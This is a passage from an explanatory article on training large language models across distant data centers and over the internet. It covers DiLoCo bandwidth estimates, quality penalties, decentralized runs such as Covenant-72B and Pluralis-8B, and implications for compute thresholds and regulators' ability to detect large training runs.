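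These figures may be somewhat too low. A new fragment leaves at every step, so two are usually in transit at once, and the simulation does not seem to account for them sharing bandwidth. Sending one fragment of 16-bit values per second takes about 5.8 Gbps by the one-way ring formula.

Google also tested the method on real links, training a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners in four US regions connected at 2 to 5 Gbps. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the run was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. The exchanges finished while the learners were computing, so the run was about as fast as one in a single data center.

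The speedup is weak evidence of how the two methods would compare on a network with enough bandwidth. The team calls the comparison "somewhat contrived" because it used only the minimum bandwidth available, whereas a large project would reserve enough in advance. The stronger result is that a few gigabits per second were enough for Decoupled DiLoCo.

### What this would mean for a frontier model

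Epoch AI's hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters, 14,400 times as many as the simulated one. Scaling up the simulated 0.17 Gbps gives 2.4 Tbps with 5-second steps. The one-way ring formula, with one 4-bit fragment per step, gives a higher figure:

2 × 7/8 × 72 trillion × 4 bits / 24 fragments / 5 seconds = 4.2 Tbps

Neither number appears in Google's paper. Both are far below the 25.6 Tbps or more that one fiber pair carries. Epoch AI estimated that data parallelism would need 6 Pbps, at least 1,400 times either number. With ideal overlap, 0.35 Pbps would be enough, but that is still about 80 to 150 times as high as the two numbers. With 16-bit values, Decoupled DiLoCo would need roughly 10 to 17 Tbps, which one fiber pair could still carry.

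Restoring a failed site could take more bandwidth than training. A returning learner has to copy the model and optimizer state from another learner, a total of three numbers per parameter, and Google allows 24 steps for this. With 72 trillion parameters and 16 bits per number, finishing the copy in that time would take about 29 Tbps. A company that wanted to restore sites without pausing the run would therefore need a second fiber pair on some routes.

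All of this assumes that the model would learn as well as it does with data parallelism. Google has compared the quality of Decoupled DiLoCo only up to 9 billion parameters, and the model in Epoch AI's scenario is 8,000 times larger. The scenario also has 23 sites, while Google tested at most 16 learners. A company could combine neighboring sites into one learner, but those sites would then need the much faster links that data parallelism requires.

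Charles and colleagues found that DiLoCo works best with larger batches than data parallelism does. For a 2.4-billion-parameter model and four DiLoCo replicas, their formulas give an optimal batch about 3.3 times as large as data parallelism's. Larger batches make each training step longer, which may further reduce the bandwidth DiLoCo needs.

### The cost in quality

Charles and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison, training models of up to 2.4 billion parameters with many combinations of settings and keeping the best result for each method. They used the trends in those results to choose settings for models with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters. All runs in the table exchanged weights every 30 steps. The percentages show how much higher or lower DiLoCo's loss was than data parallelism's.

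| Parameters | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

(For four replicas at 4 billion parameters, the paper prints +0.18%, but the losses it lists give +0.27%.)

Adding replicas raises the loss, but by less in larger models. The evidence for this effect of model size is weaker than the paper suggests. With four replicas, the penalty stopped shrinking at 2.4 billion parameters. The fitted curves imply that training with four replicas should reach a lower loss than data parallelism at around 4 billion parameters, but its loss was still slightly higher at 10 billion. One possible reason is that Charles and colleagues did not tune the settings of the two largest models directly.

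A small increase in loss can be equivalent to losing a lot of compute. By the fitted curve for data parallelism, a 1.1% higher loss at 2.4 billion parameters is equivalent to losing about 20% of the training compute. The 0.3% higher loss at 10 billion parameters is equivalent to losing about 6%, close to the 5% delay that Epoch AI allows for communication. A company would have to weigh the lost compute against the cost of more fiber.

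The comparison with data parallelism also understates how much splitting a run raises the loss. DiLoCo with a single replica, which saves no communication, had a lower loss than data parallelism at every model size because the outer step itself helps. A company with one large campus could also use single-replica DiLoCo. At 10 billion parameters, using two replicas instead of one did not raise the loss, but using four raised it by about 0.5%.

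Splitting hurts training for two reasons. First, replicas drift apart during the H steps they take alone, so their average change approximates the update from closely synchronized training less well (*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, 2026). Second, if the total batch stays the same, each replica gets a smaller share of it. *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (2026) shows that this makes training noisier in a simplified version of DiLoCo.

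Google's benchmark results for Decoupled DiLoCo are consistent with a small penalty. With eight learners, the 9-billion-parameter model averaged 68.0% on text benchmarks, compared with 67.8% for data parallelism. On vision benchmarks it averaged 55.3%, compared with 56.2%, and the vision average was lower at all three model sizes tested, by 0.8 to 2.1 points. For Gemma models, Douillard gives overall averages of 64.1% for Decoupled DiLoCo and 64.4% for data parallelism. Benchmark scores vary by a point or so for many reasons, so a 0.3% difference in loss would probably not be detectable in them.

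The limit on how far the sites can compress their updates is sharper. In a test on a 2-billion-parameter model, 4-bit values raised the loss by only 0.09% compared with 16-bit values, but 2-bit values raised it by 32% and 1-bit values by 83%. These results apply to simple rounding. SparseLoCo, a variant described in *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026), instead sends only the largest values and saves the rest for later updates.

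The least favorable result comes from Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (2026). In *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*, they trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model with H = 100 across three public supercomputers: Snellius in the Netherlands, LUMI in Finland and Frontier in Tennessee. The model reached a perplexity of 34.7, compared with 28.2 when trained on Snellius alone and 37.5 when trained on only LUMI and Snellius. Since loss is the logarithm of perplexity, the three-site model's loss was about 6% higher than that of the Snellius-only model. Charles and colleagues found a penalty of less than 1% for up to four replicas at nearly the same model size.

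Palanciyan and colleagues attribute the gap to their strict controls. They gave both methods the same number of tokens, steps and examples per step. In an earlier project, Photon, by contrast, sites had beaten central training by taking about eight times as many steps with higher learning rates.

Tuning probably matters more. Charles and colleagues also gave both methods the same number of tokens, but they tuned the learning rates and batch size for each. Palanciyan and colleagues took their outer settings from the 2023 DiLoCo paper. Their inner learning rate was too low even for central training, where a higher rate reduced perplexity from 28.2 to 24.5.

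The run was also short, with fewer than 7 training tokens per parameter, while Charles and colleagues used 20. Google found that Decoupled DiLoCo did slightly worse than data parallelism on small amounts of data and slightly better on large amounts. LUMI and Frontier also dropped out before the end and Snellius finished alone, so 34.7 does not measure three-site training alone. The experiment shows how much a team can lose with untuned settings, which is a risk at frontier scale because runs are too expensive to repeat many times for tuning.

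### Reinforcement learning across sites

Reinforcement learning is easier to divide between data centers because its two main parts, generation and training, communicate little. One group of chips, the rollout workers, generates answers to prompts. A reward system scores the answers, and another group of chips, the trainers, uses the scores to update the model. The trainers then send the new weights to the rollout workers. The generated text is small, so nearly all the traffic is weights. Generation can take more than 90% of the time, so it is attractive to run it on spare chips at other sites.

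*TensorHub* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this at ByteDance with a 9-billion-parameter model. Sixteen GPUs in one data center trained the model, and eight in another ran four copies of it to generate text. Each machine had a 200 Gbps connection to the other site.

Without TensorHub, all four copies fetched the weights over the long-distance link, and each GPU waited 7.8 seconds. TensorHub sends the weights over the link only once. The first copy waited 2.5 seconds, and the others got the weights from within their own data center in 0.45 seconds. This shortened a full training step from 68 to 60 seconds. When a spare copy in ordinary memory received the weights in the background, the first copy waited only 0.21 seconds.

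Ye and colleagues say such updates typically happen every few minutes to tens of minutes. For a 72-trillion-parameter model at 16 bits, sending one copy to a data center every ten minutes would require an average of 1.9 Tbps. If the rollout workers had to stop during each transfer and could be idle for only 5% of the time, the link would need about 38 Tbps, which would take one to two fiber pairs.

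## Training over the internet and rules based on compute

A company that links its own campuses can lay more fiber when it needs more bandwidth, but volunteers and small firms that pool their machines over the internet have to use the connections they already have. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) use "distributed training" for one organization coordinating several distant data centers, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, and "decentralized training" for a community contributing machines that no central organization coordinates. No project had fully achieved decentralized training when they wrote, but several startups were working toward it, hoping to build collectively owned models that could rival those of the largest companies.

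### How slow ordinary connections are

Home internet connections typically upload at about 60 Mbps, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). A single fiber pair at 51.2 Tbps carries about 850,000 times as much. Epoch AI calculates how long it would take to train DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, over such connections with plain data parallelism:

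14.8 trillion tokens / 63 million tokens per batch = 235,000 steps

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits / 60 Mbps = 8.3 days per exchange

235,000 steps × 8.3 days = about 5,300 years

Epoch AI rounds this to 5,000 years. By the same arithmetic, exchanging only every 500 steps, as in DiLoCo, would shorten it to about 11 years, and also sending 4 bits per value instead of 32 would cut it to 16 months. That is still a long time for communication alone, so internet projects have looked for other ways to reduce it.

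### Sending only the largest changes

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe how they used SparseLoCo, the DiLoCo variant mentioned earlier, to train a 72-billion-parameter model. After 30 steps alone, a participant works out how much its weights have changed and adds 95% of what it left unsent in earlier rounds. It cuts this total into chunks of 4,096 values, picks the 64 largest in each chunk, rounds them to 2 bits and sends them. Whatever it did not send, including the rounding error, stays in a buffer for the next round:

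total = 0.95 × old buffer + new change

new buffer = total − values sent

Small changes in the same direction add up in the buffer until they are large enough to send. This is probably why 2-bit values work here, although simple rounding to 2 bits did badly in Google's test.

Each of the 64 values sent from a chunk of 4,096 parameters takes 14 bits, 2 for the value and 12 for its position in the chunk. This averages about 0.22 bits per parameter (64 × 14 / 4,096), or 1/146 of the traffic needed to send every value at 32 bits.

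With this method, participants pick different values, so each one downloads everyone else's update separately, and its downloads grow with the number of participants. With 37 or more participants, each would download more than in a ring all-reduce with 4-bit values. *SPICE* (Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having each participant send its largest changes to only a few others, chosen at random each round. With 32 copies of a model, SPICE reached a lower loss than methods that send whole models to a few peers, and it sent less data. But the model in that test had only 134 million parameters.

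### Compressing what passes between layers

SparseLoCo requires every participant to hold a full copy of the model. For Covenant-72B, each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 data center GPUs. People with a single consumer GPU can take part only if the model's layers are spread over several machines, as in pipeline parallelism. The machines then have to pass intermediate results forward and gradients back for every small piece of the batch.

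*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the startup Pluralis Research built for training over the internet. Its 8.6-billion-parameter model represents each token with 5,120 numbers at every boundary between machines. At 32 bits per number, a sequence of 4,096 tokens comes to 671 megabits, which takes 3.4 seconds to send at 200 Mbps. The GPUs need only about 0.3 seconds to process the same sequence.

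Pluralis cuts this traffic a hundredfold by changing the model. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total. Pluralis forces these outputs to be combinations of the same 51 or so patterns, so a machine can describe them with about 51 numbers per token instead of 5,120. The sending machine first subtracts the fixed part of each token's starting values, which the receiver already has. The receiver can then rebuild the full result exactly.

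The compression therefore loses no information in transit, but it limits what the layers can express. Avraham and colleagues compared their run with a centralized one and found only a slightly higher loss. Both runs used the compression, though, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the compression itself raises the loss. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* suggests how large that effect might be. In a 512-million-parameter model, eightfold compression between layers raised the loss by 3.8%, and 96-fold compression raised it by 8.1%. DiLoCo with up to eight replicas raised the loss by about 1% to 2% at similar sizes. In a 178-million-parameter model, eightfold compression raised the loss by only about 2.3%, so there is no sign yet that the penalty shrinks as models grow.

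### The main runs so far

The FLOP figures for Consilience 40B and Covenant-72B are estimates from the usual rule of 6 × parameters × tokens.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Connection per participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6×10^22 | about 300 Mbps |
| Consilience 40B (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9×10^23 | – |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8×10^23 | 500 Mbps down, 110 Mbps up |
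| Pluralis-8B (May–June 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1×10^22 | at least 200 Mbps, median 703 Mbps |

The startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 with DiLoCo and 8-bit values on up to 14 machines with eight H100s each. The machines computed for about 38 minutes between exchanges. An exchange took 7 minutes according to Epoch AI, and 8.3 minutes with all 14 machines according to Lidin and colleagues. The speed of roughly 300 Mbps in the table is derived from the longer time.

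Nous Research trained Consilience 40B with a method that sends compressed updates at every step. The model scored 24.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing gives 25%. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7%. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, Nous Research said the run proved that training over the internet works at this scale, then moved on to several new models with more emphasis on quality.

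Covenant-72B did much better, with 67.1% on MMLU. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained centrally on 2 trillion tokens, scored 65.6% in the same evaluation. Covenant-72B was weaker on some other tests, such as HellaSwag (80.6% against 84.3%). This is the best evidence so far that a model trained over the internet can match a centralized one of similar size, but the comparison is loose because Llama 2 dates from 2023 and the two models learned from different data. Lidin and colleagues think the different data explains most of the differences in scores. According to the newsletter *ImportAI 449*, the model would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but was a bit old-fashioned for 2026.

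The connection speeds reported for Covenant-72B are harder to accept. Lidin and colleagues report that 20 participants needed 70 seconds for each exchange, after 20 minutes of computing. At 0.22 bits per parameter, one update is about 16 gigabits, which takes 143 seconds to upload at the printed speed of 110 Mbps. Downloading the other 19 updates at the printed 500 Mbps takes another ten minutes. At these speeds, the GPUs would have been computing only about 60% of the time, compared with the 94.5% in the paper. To finish in 70 seconds, each participant would need a download speed of more than 4 Gbps. The reported exchange time is roughly right if the speeds are in megabytes per second, but then the participants had connections more typical of a data center than of a home.

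Pluralis-8B is the better test of ordinary hardware. Over 40 days, 330 machines, most of them with consumer GPUs, constantly joined and left the run, with up to about 60 connected at any time. The run processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing capacity as a centralized run on H100s would have. However, Pluralis's own machines in data centers did a good part of the work. They alone handled the first and last groups of layers, which took 30% of the pooled capacity, and they helped with all the other groups.

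No completed internet run larger than Covenant-72B appears to have been made public since. Covenant AI, the company behind that model, left Bittensor, the blockchain network it had used, in April 2026. The remaining community renamed the project Teutonic and planned a model with a trillion parameters, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). There is no sign that it finished one. greyAll's model card for *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* describes a smaller model, with 110 billion parameters, whose weights were still random.

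### Why chips are the harder limit

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models such as Grok 4. But the compute used in these runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold at the frontier. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years.

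Epoch AI does not expect bandwidth to prevent this. INTELLECT-1 used only two methods to save bandwidth, and Epoch AI estimates that 4-bit values and sparser updates would allow a model eight times larger, with 64 times the compute. But Ege Erdil, then also at Epoch AI, told Transformer in *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that training a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers is almost impossible because the internet is too slow and unreliable. Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B show that these problems are manageable at their scale, which is still far below the frontier.

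Model quality may fall as more participants join. Epoch AI calculates from the results of Charles and colleagues that going from one DiLoCo replica to eight is like losing a third of the training compute. If that trend continued to 10,000 replicas, a run would need six times as much compute as a centralized one. This is a long extrapolation, since the experiments stopped at eight.

The bigger obstacle, in Epoch AI's view, is getting enough chips. It compares internet training with two other networks:

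- Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.4×10^18 operations per second at its peak. At that speed, a 100-day training run would come to about 2×10^25 FLOP, similar to GPT-4's generation of models.
- Bitcoin's computing network is worth about $30 billion. For AI, that would buy roughly a gigawatt data center, enough for a run of 3×10^27 FLOP.

From these cases, Epoch AI concludes that internet runs could grow 50- to 5,000-fold and that their fast growth could last another three to six years. That duration seems too long, because at 20-fold growth a year even a 5,000-fold increase takes only 2.8 years. By then the frontier, growing fivefold a year, would have risen about 90-fold, and internet runs would still be well behind. This supports Epoch AI's main conclusion that internet runs will not catch up this decade.

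The 2026 runs have not narrowed the gap. Covenant-72B, which was already under way when Epoch AI made its estimate, used about a thousandth as much compute as Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. If frontier compute has kept growing fivefold a year since then, the largest runs of late 2026 used around 5×10^27 FLOP, or 10,000 times as much as Covenant-72B. To stay on its own trend, internet training would have needed a run of about 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026.

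The machines in the Pluralis-8B volunteer run had a combined peak capacity equal to about 40 H100s, while Epoch AI puts Amazon's New Carlisle site at about 300,000. The supply of volunteers did not limit the run. Pluralis admitted 208 of the 612 machines or networks that asked to join, and the slowest part of the run was the last group of layers, which was on Pluralis's own machines. Pluralis did not add more machines there because extra copies of those layers might have drifted apart and slowed learning. Even with three times as many volunteers, the run would have had far less capacity than a frontier data center.

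### What compute thresholds cover

Some AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, for example. A rule that counts all the FLOP used to train a model applies equally whether the chips were on one campus or on 23. Splitting a run can even push it over a threshold sooner, because methods like DiLoCo may need more compute to reach the same quality. If the chips have many owners, it is less certain whether a rule applies, because that depends on how each law defines a developer and a training run.

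For now, the question is mostly theoretical for internet training. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of 10^25 FLOP, and a run at Pluralis-8B's average speed would take about 36 years to reach that threshold. Governments face more practical problems in finding out about a large run and deciding who is responsible for it.

### Detection and responsibility

Kryś and colleagues argue that regulators have relied on frontier training taking place in a few large data centers, which are easy to find and belong to a few companies. They warn that training methods that need little communication could make it easier for a developer to avoid oversight by splitting up a training run. They also worry that if a true peer-to-peer network trained and ran a dangerous model, there might be no one who could be ordered to shut it down and no single site to switch off.

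Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, told Transformer that such fears are overstated. Only about a dozen companies own data centers with enough compute for frontier models, even if they spread the work over several sites. Governments can track these companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers know which customers rent large amounts of compute. If a frontier training run were split across several sites, each site would still be too large to hide, and so would the work of laying fiber between them.

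Governments that want to detect frontier training would do better to watch chips and power than cables. Chips and sites are still good signs of it. In Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt scenario, each of the 23 sites has hundreds of megawatts of power, which is hard to miss. Fiber is a weaker sign than it was in 2025, because Decoupled DiLoCo might need only one or two fiber pairs per link even for a model as large as the one in that scenario, and a company could lease those on existing routes without digging a trench.

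Kryś and colleagues agree with much of this. They expect the largest companies to stay ahead, since those companies can adopt any useful method that internet projects invent, and they think export controls on chips will remain relevant. They also see benefits in decentralized training, including less concentration of power and a way to learn from private data without collecting it in one place. They are mainly concerned about models somewhat behind the frontier, which more people would be able to train. Epoch AI similarly argues that if enforcement depends on large data centers, internet projects limit which models regulation can reach.

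So far, every large training run over the internet has had an organizer that a government could identify. Pluralis decided which machines could join its run and could remove any of them by refusing to renew its credentials. Avraham and colleagues say that no single party holds the full model in their system, but in this run Pluralis had machines working on every group of layers and saved copies of the weights during training. Covenant-72B was open to anyone with the right hardware, but all participants exchanged updates through Cloudflare's storage, and a validator chose which updates to use. Either company could probably have stopped the run it supported.

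This may not last, since the Teutonic community has continued without Covenant AI. If such a network succeeds, the developer will be harder to identify, especially if the network's members change during training.

Reinforcement learning could also weaken the argument that there is little cause for concern, as Transformer's article acknowledges, because separate machines can do most of the work. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way in 2025 to train INTELLECT-2, starting from an existing 32-billion-parameter model. The machines that generated text used four times as much compute as those that updated the model. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though they say reinforcement learning methods in general may be the cause. If developers spend a growing share of their compute on reinforcement learning, they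 could do more of their training at smaller sites that are harder to spot, but they would still need the chips.
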